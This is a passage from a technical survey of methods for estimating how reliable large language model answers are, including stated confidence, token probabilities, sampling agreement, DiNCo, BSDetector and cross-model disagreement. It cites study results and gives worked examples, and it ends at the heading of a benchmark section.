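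Reading confidence from hedging words requires a scale that turns phrases into numbers. People can assign the values by hand, a program can learn them from questions with known answers, or a second LLM can judge each phrase in context. These scales can differ, so "I believe" might count as 0.7 on one and 0.5 on another.

A user can also repeat the request and average the stated confidence for answers with the same meaning. In Wang and Zhang's tests, this raised the mean AUROC of a single percentage from 0.72 to 0.81. However, it requires sampling several responses, which takes more computation than asking once.

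### From early tests to the models of 2026

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had LLMs state a confidence level with each answer. Tian and colleagues (2023) asked for a score between 0 and 100, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, and also tried asking for several guesses at once. Xiong and colleagues (2024) had the model reason first. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) cites the Tian and Xiong studies as evidence that stated confidence tends to be too high. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) reports the same problem with OpenAI's models of the time, whose ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 almost always exceeded 90.

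Some models still overstate their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, stated an average confidence of about 98 but was right only about 82% of the time. Nearly all its reports were between 90 and 100. Subtracting 16 points from each would correct the average but would not help a user identify the wrong answers, about 18 in every hundred. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. It was close to calibrated in the study's clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

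*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models beat the human tester, while several did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

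Overconfidence can produce that last result even when a model is usually right. Suppose each question has four options. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.188. A model that always states 98% and is right 80% of the time gets a slightly worse score, 0.192, because each wrong answer has a squared error of 0.96.

The error in stated confidence also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. An operator who set a threshold using easy questions would therefore let through too many wrong answers on hard ones.

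### Trained style and useful rankings

These results fit a deeper objection, that stated confidence may reflect how a model has learned to talk rather than its chance of being right. Chen and Mueller point out that developers train LLMs to produce convincing responses. A model that has learned to sound sure will write "95%" for the same reason that it writes "certainly". Wang and Zhang raise this concern too, and their tests may include an example of stated confidence depending too much on the instructions. One method they tested, SteerConf, asks the same question with prompts that encourage more or less caution, then combines the confidence levels the model states. GPT-5-mini's combined confidence was too low, which they think was probably because the model overreacted to the most cautious prompt.

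Inflated confidence reports can still rank answers correctly, and they can be calibrated afterwards. Suppose a model's chances of being right on three questions are 50%, 70% and 90%, and it states 90%, 94% and 98%. The stated figures are too high, but their order is right. If the model states 95% for all three, the ranking is lost and no correction to those figures can restore it. If training inflates confidence most on the questions the model is least likely to get right, the order may reverse.

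Some evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence can help predict whether it will succeed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The stated probabilities ranked the problems with an AUROC of 0.714, even though all of them were at least 50%. But the model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, and a model may be worse at rating a finished answer, when it already has a plausible argument in front of it.

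### Medical examination questions

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence with a white-box measure, the probability of the token for the chosen answer. They gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, with the temperature set to 0. The prompt asked for only the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. They excluded Claude and Gemini models because these did not provide token probabilities at the time.

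| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Token probability ranked the answers better than stated confidence did for every model. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different ranges, 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability.) The models mostly stated confidences above 80, in multiples of 5, which left few distinct values to rank by. Even with the best threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones were above it.

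GPT-4o did best on both measures and answered 89% of the questions correctly. With the best threshold on stated confidence, a system would answer about 62% of the questions and get 5% of those wrong. With the best threshold on token probability, it would answer about 72% and get 2% of those wrong. The researchers chose both thresholds using the same questions, so results on new ones would probably be somewhat worse.

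The pattern held when the researchers changed the temperature, told the model that it was a medical expert, asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 or included three solved examples. It also held for examinations in other languages. However, token probability performed poorly on questions from mainland China, where its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The study's main prompt did not let the models reason before they rated their own answers, and all nine models date from 2024 or earlier. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well current reasoning models can rate their own answers. The alternative it favours is also unavailable for many current reasoning models.

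Sampling is a partial substitute. When a model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, the share of samples at a temperature of 1 that choose a letter estimates that letter's probability. Bentegeac and colleagues consider repeated sampling impractical in a clinic. It is also imprecise, since ten samples often cannot distinguish a probability of 95% from one of 100%, which matters because the best thresholds for GPT-4 and GPT-4o were close to 100%.

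### BSDetector

Samples and self-reports may fail on different questions, which is the case for combining them. Chen and Mueller's method, BSDetector, does so with eight requests:

1. Generate the answer to be checked, at a temperature of 0.
2. Draw five more answers at a temperature of 1, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.
3. Compare each with the original. The similarity *s*ᵢ is 1 minus the probability, according to an NLI model, that the two contradict each other. A second value, *r*ᵢ, is 1 if the answers match exactly and 0 if not.
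4. Ask the model whether its original answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain, then ask whether it is really sure. Score the replies as 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively.
5. Combine the average agreement, *O*, with the average self-rating, *S*.

The formulas are

$$O = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(0.8\,s_i + 0.2\,r_i\right), \qquad C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$$

The three-way choice replaces a scale of 0 to 100 on which nearly everything scored above 90. Suppose the original answer is G12C, and of the five samples, three are G12C and two are G12D. If the NLI model classifies each pair with full certainty, *O* is 0.6. If the model first selects "correct" for its answer and then "not sure", *S* is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.645.

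One of Chen and Mueller's reasons for adding the self-rating was that a model may repeat the same nonsensical answer in every sample. But the weights limit how much the self-rating can help. If all five samples repeat a false answer and the model then rejects that answer twice, the confidence is still 0.7, higher than for the G12C answer above. An operator who worries about consistent errors could give *S* more weight or flag any answer that the model itself calls incorrect. (The paper says to raise the weight of 0.7 when the self-ratings are trustworthy, but in its formula that would reduce their influence.)

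The table shows AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Questions | Samples only | Self-rating only | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 |
| School mathematics (SVAMP) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 |

Combining the two signals explains only part of the gain, because the samples-only version also lacked the step-by-step prompt and the exact-match term. Without the step-by-step prompt, BSDetector's score on GSM8K fell to 0.837, barely above the self-rating alone. Much of the benefit on that set seems to have come from checking a quick answer against more careful ones. A current model that always reasons gives no quick answer to check. On trivia, the method still scored 0.792 without the prompt, well above either signal alone.

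### Normalising by rival answers

BSDetector uses the self-rating without correcting it. DiNCo (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), which Wang and Stengel-Eskin published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, corrects it first. They propose that when a model has little information about a subject, merely reading a claim makes it rate the claim as more likely. For example, a model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

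To test this, they had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, and measured its confidence using token probabilities. Its confidence across the ten answers often added up to more than 100%. The total was higher on average for questions it had answered wrongly, as the idea predicts.

DiNCo therefore divides the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in that answer and its rivals. Suppose a model, in separate requests, gives 90% to the claim that sotorasib targets G12C and 80% to the claim that it targets G12D. At most one can be the intended target, but the two confidences add up to 170%. The normalised confidence in G12C is

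$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.8} = 0.53$$

and the confidence in G12D is 0.47. The model still prefers G12C, but only slightly. The table compares this question with two others.

| Stated confidence in the answer | Stated confidence in its rival | Total | Normalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.70 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.70 |

DiNCo never divides by less than 1, so the last two answers keep their original confidence. The first two answers tie for the highest confidence before normalising, but afterwards the first has the lowest of the three. Normalising can therefore improve the ranking as well as the calibration.

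Each claim must be put to the model in a separate request. A model that sees both claims at once can make its percentages add up to 100 by arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency. Asking for a full distribution has this weakness.

Real rivals may overlap, so an NLI model supplies two weights. With *c*(*y*) for the stated confidence in *y*, the full formula for an answer *y*₀ is

$$C_{\text{norm}}(y_0) = \frac{c(y_0)}{\max\left(1,\; c(y_0) + \sum_{y} c(y)\,u(y)\,k(y)\right)}$$

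The weight *u* is lower for a rival that repeats other rivals, and *k* is lower for one that does not contradict the original answer. If the second claim were "Sotorasib targets a mutant form of KRAS", *k* would be close to 0 and the confidence in G12C would stay near 0.9. Without these weights, the AUROC of the normalised confidence for Qwen3-8B on trivia fell from 0.853 to 0.778.

Finally, DiNCo averages the normalised confidence with the share of samples that match the answer. If three of five samples say G12C, the result is (0.53 + 0.6)/2, or about 0.57. If all five do, it is about 0.77. Normalising does not help when a model is highly confident in a false answer, because it will give the rival answers low confidence and the total across all the answers will stay near 1.

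The main version of DiNCo uses token probabilities. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a text-only version, in which the model lists the rival answers and states its confidence as a number. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for large models. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands of confidence. A lower calibration error is better.

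| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidates with stated confidence | 0.632, 0.338 | 0.566, 0.535 |
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.750, 0.220 | 0.748, 0.170 |
| DiNCo, text only | 0.605, 0.161 | 0.697, 0.079 |
| DiNCo with token probabilities | 0.786, 0.089 | 0.762, 0.088 |

With text alone, DiNCo was better calibrated than the share of agreeing samples but ranked answers worse. An operator who only needs to decide which answers to withhold would have done better to use all ten requests for samples, and could have calibrated the agreement scores afterwards. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also report that DiNCo with ten requests beat agreement among 100 samples, but that test used Qwen3-8B with token probabilities.

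### Letting the model choose among its own answers

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, take the opposite approach to DiNCo and show the model all the rivals together:

1. Generate the answer to be checked, then sample several more. The main tests used eight.
2. Group the answers by meaning with an NLI model, using a looser rule than two-way entailment.
3. Write a multiple-choice question with one option for each group, plus "none of the above".
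4. Give this question to the same model. The confidence is the probability of the token for the option that contains the original answer.

For sotorasib, the options might be G12C, G12D and "none of the above". Wang and Stengel-Eskin's objection to showing competing answers together applies less here, because the model picks a letter instead of writing percentages that must add up to 100.

Across seven open models, the method's AUROC was between 0.924 and 0.940 on TriviaQA and between 0.821 and 0.853 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Both the sampling and the grouping improved the AUROC on TriviaQA. When the model was given only its original answer, which makes the method equivalent to P(True), the AUROC fell to between 0.737 and 0.890. When every sample became a separate option, it fell to between 0.874 and 0.914, because answers with the same meaning split the probability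 between them. The full method also had a better Brier score than P(True) for every model on both datasets. With two extra samples, it performed comparably to some methods that used sixteen.

Clustered Self-Assessment is a white-box method because it needs token probabilities, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge rules out many closed models. A user who sees only text could ask the model the multiple-choice question repeatedly and count how often it picks each option, but the published results do not cover that version. The results may also not carry over to chat models, because the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were base versions, without the later training that teaches a model to converse. If that training is what makes stated confidence unreliable, base models avoid much of the problem.

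## When agreement and correctness come apart

Clustered Self-Assessment asks a model to choose among the answers in its own samples, so if every sample repeats the same false answer, the only other option is "none of the above". Consistent errors like this violate the assumption that errors vary between samples. The assumption that varied answers are less likely to be right also fails when a question has several acceptable answers.

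### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers disagree about whether repeated sampling measures epistemic uncertainty, which better knowledge would remove, or aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) class disagreement among one model's samples as aleatoric, because they take the model as given and treat its answers as random draws from a fixed distribution. For them, epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether this is the right model to ask. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) describe the intuition behind much hallucination detection, that a model's certainty is low when it lacks the knowledge to answer. On that view, the same disagreement is mostly epistemic.

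With six samples for G12C and four for G12D, the degree measure is 0.48 whether the uncertainty is called aleatoric or epistemic. But an operator who took "aleatoric" to mean irreducible would wrongly conclude that looking the drug up was pointless. Sotorasib has one intended target, and a model with better knowledge of pharmacology would name it every time.

### Four questions that mislead the score

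The table shows four invented sets of ten samples. The third question is the Super Bowl example from Lin and colleagues, as it stood in 2023.

| Question | Sampled answers | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the tongue tastes sweetness? | "The tip", ten times | 0 | No |
| Name a piece by Beethoven. | Ten different pieces | 2.303 | Yes |
| When did the Philadelphia Eagles win their latest Super Bowl? | 2017 five times, 2018 five times | 0.693 | Yes, for different readings |
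| What does sotorasib target? (The prompt includes a leaflet that wrongly says G12D.) | G12D, ten times | 0 | No |

A system with a cut-off of 0.5 nats would give both false answers and withhold both sets of right ones.

People taste sweetness wherever they have taste buds, but a popular diagram assigns it to the tip of the tongue. A model that learned from text based on the diagram may repeat the mistake in every sample. If it does, drawing more samples would only repeat the mistake more times. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that their method detects errors of this kind, or falsehoods that training has rewarded.

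The Beethoven question has the opposite problem. Measuring similarity by absence of contradiction would lower the score, because ten pieces by Beethoven do not contradict one another. But the poor answers about the plague of Athens didn't contradict one another either, so that measure failed to flag them. It is safer to pick one answer and check it with a question that has a single right reply, such as whether Beethoven wrote the "Appassionata" sonata.

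The Super Bowl question is ambiguous, since "when" could mean the season or the date of the game. A five-to-five split could come from this ambiguity or from the model guessing, and one set of samples is not enough to tell which. To distinguish them, *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates several interpretations of a question and then several answers for each. It places interpretations and answers in one graph, links the two groups, and smooths the similarities with the same heat kernel as kernel language entropy. The paper applies this method to requests about clinical data that a model must turn into database queries.

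A simpler calculation shows why the extra layer helps. If there are *K* interpretations with equal numbers of answers, the entropy of all the answers splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\text{answers}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\text{answers} \mid k) + I$$

The average entropy within an interpretation measures instability. The remainder, *I*, measures how much the answers depend on the interpretation chosen. Suppose all five answers about the season are 2017 and all five about the date are 2018. The total entropy is 0.693 and the average within an interpretation is zero, so all of the entropy comes from ambiguity. Now suppose two versions of the sotorasib question each produce three answers of G12C and two of G12D. The total entropy and the average within a version are both 0.673, so none of the entropy comes from ambiguity.

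If a question is ambiguous, a system can ask the user which reading they meant or answer both, whereas instability is a reason to abstain. The method works only if the model lists the reading the user had in mind.

The leaflet is the most troubling case for systems that retrieve documents before answering. The model's answers split six to four without the leaflet, which the score flagged, but the warning disappeared when the model was given the leaflet and copied its error. An operator could compare samples drawn with and without the document, but the two sets will also differ whenever a correct document fixes a mistake, which is the purpose of retrieval. The comparison can show that an answer depends on the document, but someone still has to check whether the document is right.

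### How often models repeat an error

Farquhar and colleagues argue indirectly that confabulations are a main category of error. Their embedding regression baseline, the classifier trained on hidden states, can in principle detect errors of any kind, yet semantic entropy outperformed it. If most errors had been consistent across samples, the classifier should have done better. But the classifier may have been weak, and the experiment used models from 2023.

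In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured consistent errors. They took a model's answer at a temperature of 0 and drew 15 more at 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, judged by two-way entailment, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They tested nine open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

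The researchers then tested how well different methods detect each type of error. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they built one test set in which every wrong answer was consistent and another in which every wrong answer varied. The table averages the AUROCs over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
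| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best on errors that varied and the worst on consistent errors. Its individual AUROCs on consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A result slightly below chance is almost guaranteed by the definition of semantic entropy. If every consistent error scores zero, no right answer can score lower, so the method can at best tie the two. If 90% of right answers also score zero and the rest score higher, the AUROC is 0.45.

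Semantic entropy's AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a small model makes 70 varying errors and 30 consistent ones, and a larger model makes only 20 varying errors but the same 30 consistent ones. Using the averages in the table, AUROC would fall from about 0.76 to about 0.63, even though the larger model makes half as many errors. Hamidieh and colleagues observed a similar decline on trivia questions, where self-disagreement tended to rank answers less well for larger Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They did not test whether consistent errors were the cause.

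The temperature that Tan and colleagues used probably inflates their count of consistent errors. If a model gives a wrong answer 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, as in the two-token example at the start, it gives that answer 88% of the time at 0.5. The chance that 15 samples all repeat the answer rises from about 1% to 15%. Some of the errors counted as consistent would therefore vary at the temperature that Farquhar and colleagues used. Neither study covers the largest models of 2026.

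Token probabilities offer only limited help. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities from all the sampled answers, so that each can catch some errors the other misses. It acknowledges that hallucinations remain difficult to identify when the model is consistently confident in them.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model can also be consistently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi and colleagues first selected questions that a model answered correctly across repeated samples, then put the same questions in two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students face a hard test, and the prompt contains a few deliberate misspellings. Each prompt also included a solved example to steer the model towards the right answer.

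The models still gave some false answers, and the researchers measured the certainty of each in three ways, using the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the false answers counted as certain. This range covers only errors on questions that the model could answer, which excludes ordinary misconceptions, so it is weak evidence of the share among all errors.

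An answer can also count as "certain" here without being the same in every sample. For Mistral 7B, the threshold on token probability was 0.5, and ten samples would all begin with a token of that probability only about once in a thousand attempts. Checking for disagreement among samples would therefore catch many of these errors.

The same experiment is relevant to whether later training makes samples less varied. For about 20% of false answers, the first token had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. At a probability of 0.9 or higher, ten samples would all begin with that token about 35% of the time or more. Llama and Gemma models showed a similar pattern, and Simhi and colleagues note that earlier work also found poorer calibration after instruction tuning.

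This is evidence that later training can make false answers steadier, but it comes only from open models of at most 9 billion parameters and does not show which part of the training is responsible. Users of a closed model usually have no base version to compare it with.

*HACK* (2025) uses these distinctions to classify hallucinations by whether the model's parameters hold the required information and how certain the model is. In the tongue example, the model is highly certain but lacks the right information, while in the child setting it can give a false answer with high certainty even though it has that information. Looking up a source could supply missing information, but it is less obviously a remedy when the model already has the information and a detail of the prompt leads it to answer differently.

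### Comparing one model with others

When one model repeats a false answer, other models may answer differently. Hamidieh and colleagues use this idea to compute an uncertainty score from text alone. They define a model's epistemic uncertainty as the average similarity among its own answers minus the average similarity between its answers and those of a hypothetical ideal model, which gives the true distribution of answers. Since no ideal model exists, they substitute a group of other models.

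The calculation needs *n* answers from the model under examination, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and *n* from each of *m* comparison models. Let *q*ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ be answer *j* from comparison model *i*, and let *s* be a similarity between 0 and 1. The three quantities are

$$AU = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j)$$

$$TU = 1 - \frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s\!\left(r_k, q_j^{(i)}\right)$$

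$$EU = TU - AU$$

The paper presents total uncertainty (*TU*) as the sum of the degree measure, which it calls aleatoric uncertainty (*AU*), and epistemic uncertainty (*EU*). But *EU* is defined as the average disagreement between one model's answers and those of the comparison models, minus *AU*. *AU* therefore cancels out of the sum, and *TU* equals that average disagreement.

The next table applies the formulas to the sotorasib question with four comparison models, treating each pair of answers as either identical (1) or different (0).

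| Model under examination | Comparison models | AU | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always G12D | One always G12D, three always G12C | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always G12D | All always G12D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always G12C | All always G12C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always G12C | All always G12D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half G12C, half G12D | All always G12C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the top row, the model's samples all agree, so they give no sign that its answer is false. Only one of the four comparison models gives the same answer, so the average similarity between models is 0.25 and the total uncertainty is 0.75. A system that used this score would probably withhold the false answer. It would also withhold the right answer in the fourth row, where only the model under examination answers the drug question correctly.

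The bottom row shows a weakness in the epistemic part, *EU*, that makes *TU* safer to use. The comparison models all give the correct answer and the model under examination is guessing, yet *EU* is zero. The paper states that *EU* reaches zero only when the two distributions match, but that is true only under a further condition, which its formal proof includes. *EU* can even be negative. If the model gives G12C 60% of the time, with the same comparison models, *AU* is 0.48 and *TU* is 0.4, so *EU* is −0.08.

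### What cross-model disagreement added in tests

The main experiment used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Ten tasks covered question answering, school mathematics, translation and summarising, with 100 prompts each. Hamidieh and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. A larger Llama model graded the answers.

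They also kept the number of samples equal. Self-disagreement used ten answers from one model, and total uncertainty used two from each of the five. The table shows the AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Task | Self-disagreement (AU) | Cross-model disagreement (TU) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (German to English) | 0.74 | 0.87 |
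| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open (Google searches) | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA is the most convincing of the large ones because the models got between 29 and 42 of its 100 questions wrong. On CoQA, each model made only three to seven errors, so a few answers could have changed the AUROC a lot. The translation task has the same problem, with three to nine errors per model.

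Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 on trivia, total uncertainty has an AUROC of 0.776 in one table and 0.87 in another, apparently with the same set-up. A table of weighted scores lists the translation task at 0.32 and 0.38, far below the averages of the individual model results.

The advantage also held for two commercial models on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's score was still not far above chance.

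On trivia, taking 20 samples from one model instead of 5 raised the AUROC of self-disagreement by 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the model. One answer from each of the five models did better than 20 from any single model. Adding random noise to a model's weights and using the altered copies as comparison models also helped less than using models from different developers.

The effect on abstention was smaller than the AUROCs suggest. The five models averaged 63% accuracy on HotpotQA when they answered every question. When the system answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty scores, accuracy was 66.2% using self-disagreement and 69.2% using total uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, again answering 80% of questions, accuracy was 75% using self-disagreement and 73% using total uncertainty.

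Cross-model disagreement worked best where the models tended to get the same questions right. Hamidieh and colleagues measured this overlap for each data set and found that it correlated with the AUROC of *EU* at 0.72. The potential gain in accuracy from always picking the right model for each question correlated with that AUROC at −0.72. When this gain is large, the models answer different questions correctly, so a right answer from one often conflicts with wrong answers from the others. On school mathematics, for example, Llama 3.1 was the most accurate of the five, and comparing it with the rest lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63.

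Open-ended tasks have a similar difficulty, because two good summaries can differ from each other as much as a good one differs from a bad one. The similarity measure also matters for factual questions. Replacing the embeddings with entailment probabilities raised Mistral's AUROC for total uncertainty on trivia from 0.815 to 0.885.

### When to consult a second model

Consulting other models for every question can take longer than sampling one model repeatedly. On a single graphics processor, ten samples from one model took 244 seconds on average, and two from each of five models took 392, mostly because the computer had to load each model in turn. With five processors in parallel, the five-model total fell to about 78 seconds. Someone who uses commercial models would need access to several providers and would have to send the question to each.

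*Verify when uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule that needs less computation. As Hamidieh and colleagues describe it, the system consults a second model only when the first model's self-disagreement is moderate, and accepts answers with low disagreement as they are. This saves computation where the first model's samples already seem decisive, but the rule never checks errors that the first model makes consistently.

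Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparison with other models was most informative when self-disagreement was low. They pooled all their tasks and divided the answers into thirds by self-disagreement. In the lowest third, wrong answers had clearly higher *EU* than right ones, and the gap shrank as self-disagreement rose. The gap was also present among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement. They also describe answers with low self-disagreement as especially prone to hallucination, but their results do not show this. Errors among these answers may be rare, even if they are the errors that comparison with other models is most likely to reveal.

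Whether a second model is worth using to check these answers depends on how often it disagrees with right ones. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, all five samples agreed in 421 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 40 of them. If a second model repeated a tenth of those errors and contradicted a tenth of the right answers, consulting it in all 421 cases would expose 36 errors and cast doubt on 38 right answers. An operator might accept that if an expert could review all 74 disputed answers, but might not if they all had to be withheld.

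Tan and colleagues reduce the cost in another way. They give the finished answer to a second, open model and train a classifier on that model's hidden states to predict whether the answer is right. This takes one pass through the second model and no new answers. Their full method combines two error scores, *s*_M from the answering model's hidden states and *s*_V from the second model's:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

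The weight λ is set using labelled questions. The combination raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions. When training and test questions came from different sets, it raised the average from 0.75 to 0.83.

Setting λ to 1 uses only the second model, so it requires no access to the answering model's internals. With Llama 3.1 70B checking Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, the second model alone had an AUROC of 0.874 on consistent errors, compared with 0.825 for Qwen's own hidden states and 0.879 for both together. A user could therefore apply this version to a closed model's text if they can run a large open model and have enough labelled answers to train the classifier. The published test used only open models.

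### Rewording the question

Repeated sampling changes only the random draw, so any error that the prompt's wording causes will appear in every sample. A user can look for such errors by asking the question in several ways and comparing the answers.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues introduced one such method, SPUQ (Sampling with Perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification), in 2024. Wang and Zhang group it with methods that sample answers to altered versions of the input, while Hamidieh and colleagues describe it as sampling at different temperatures. Many current closed models fix the temperature, so rewording the input is the more widely available option.

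Suppose a model answers G12D in all ten samples when asked "What is the target of sotorasib?" but answers G12C whenever it is asked "Which KRAS mutant does sotorasib inhibit?" Drawing five samples for each wording, instead of ten for the first, raises the discrete semantic entropy from zero to 0.693 nats.

Simhi and colleagues provide some evidence that many confident errors depend on the prompt in this way. They compared the confident errors in the child setting with those in the Alice and Bob setting. For Llama on trivia, with certainty measured by token probability, 27% of the confident errors found in either setting appeared in both. Random subsets of the false answers would have overlapped by only 4%, so the researchers conclude that these errors are not noise. But the other 73% were confident errors in only one setting. In the other setting, the model either answered correctly or was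 less certain, so comparing the settings could have flagged the error.

That experiment covered only questions that the model could answer. Rewording is less likely to help with the tongue question, because the misconception concerns the fact itself and "Where do people taste sugar?" is likely to get the same answer. Rewording can also create disagreement by changing the question, as may happen if a paraphrase of the Super Bowl question drops the word "latest". An operator therefore needs to check that the paraphrases mean the same thing, perhaps with the entailment test used to compare the answers.

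### Errors that models share

All these remedies fail if every model gives the same false answer to every version of the question. Tan and colleagues report how often this kind of error is shared for one pair of models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong in the same way. This is encouraging, but Llama was five times larger and came from a different developer. Two models of similar ability, or two that learned from each other's output, may share more errors.

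TruthfulQA is a harder test because its questions target common misconceptions, which are likely to appear in many developers' training data. Cross-model disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.56 on this benchmark. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the low score to the variety of valid answers, which makes even correct models appear to disagree. Shared misconceptions would also lower the AUROC, and the published results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

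They wanted comparison models of similar size and ability, probably trained on overlapping data, so that a disagreement would be informative, but also different enough to make different mistakes. They warn that shared training data or a shared design can hide epistemic uncertainty. Choosing developers from different countries or models with different specialities might reduce the overlap, but weaker or narrower models would disagree with more correct answers.

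A shared document removes whatever independence the models had. If a system gives all five models the leaflet that names G12D, they may all give that answer, which would make total uncertainty zero. Withholding the leaflet from the comparison models would restore the disagreement. The operator would then have to consult a second source, such as the drug's official label, to find out which answer is right.

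## How the methods compare in tests

Most results so far come from researchers who proposed a method and compared it with a few others, using their own prompts, models and grading. The rankings often conflict, as they did for semantic entropy and entropy over wordings. A fairer comparison tests every method under the same conditions, as Wang and Zhang did in June 2026.

### A benchmark of 24 methods

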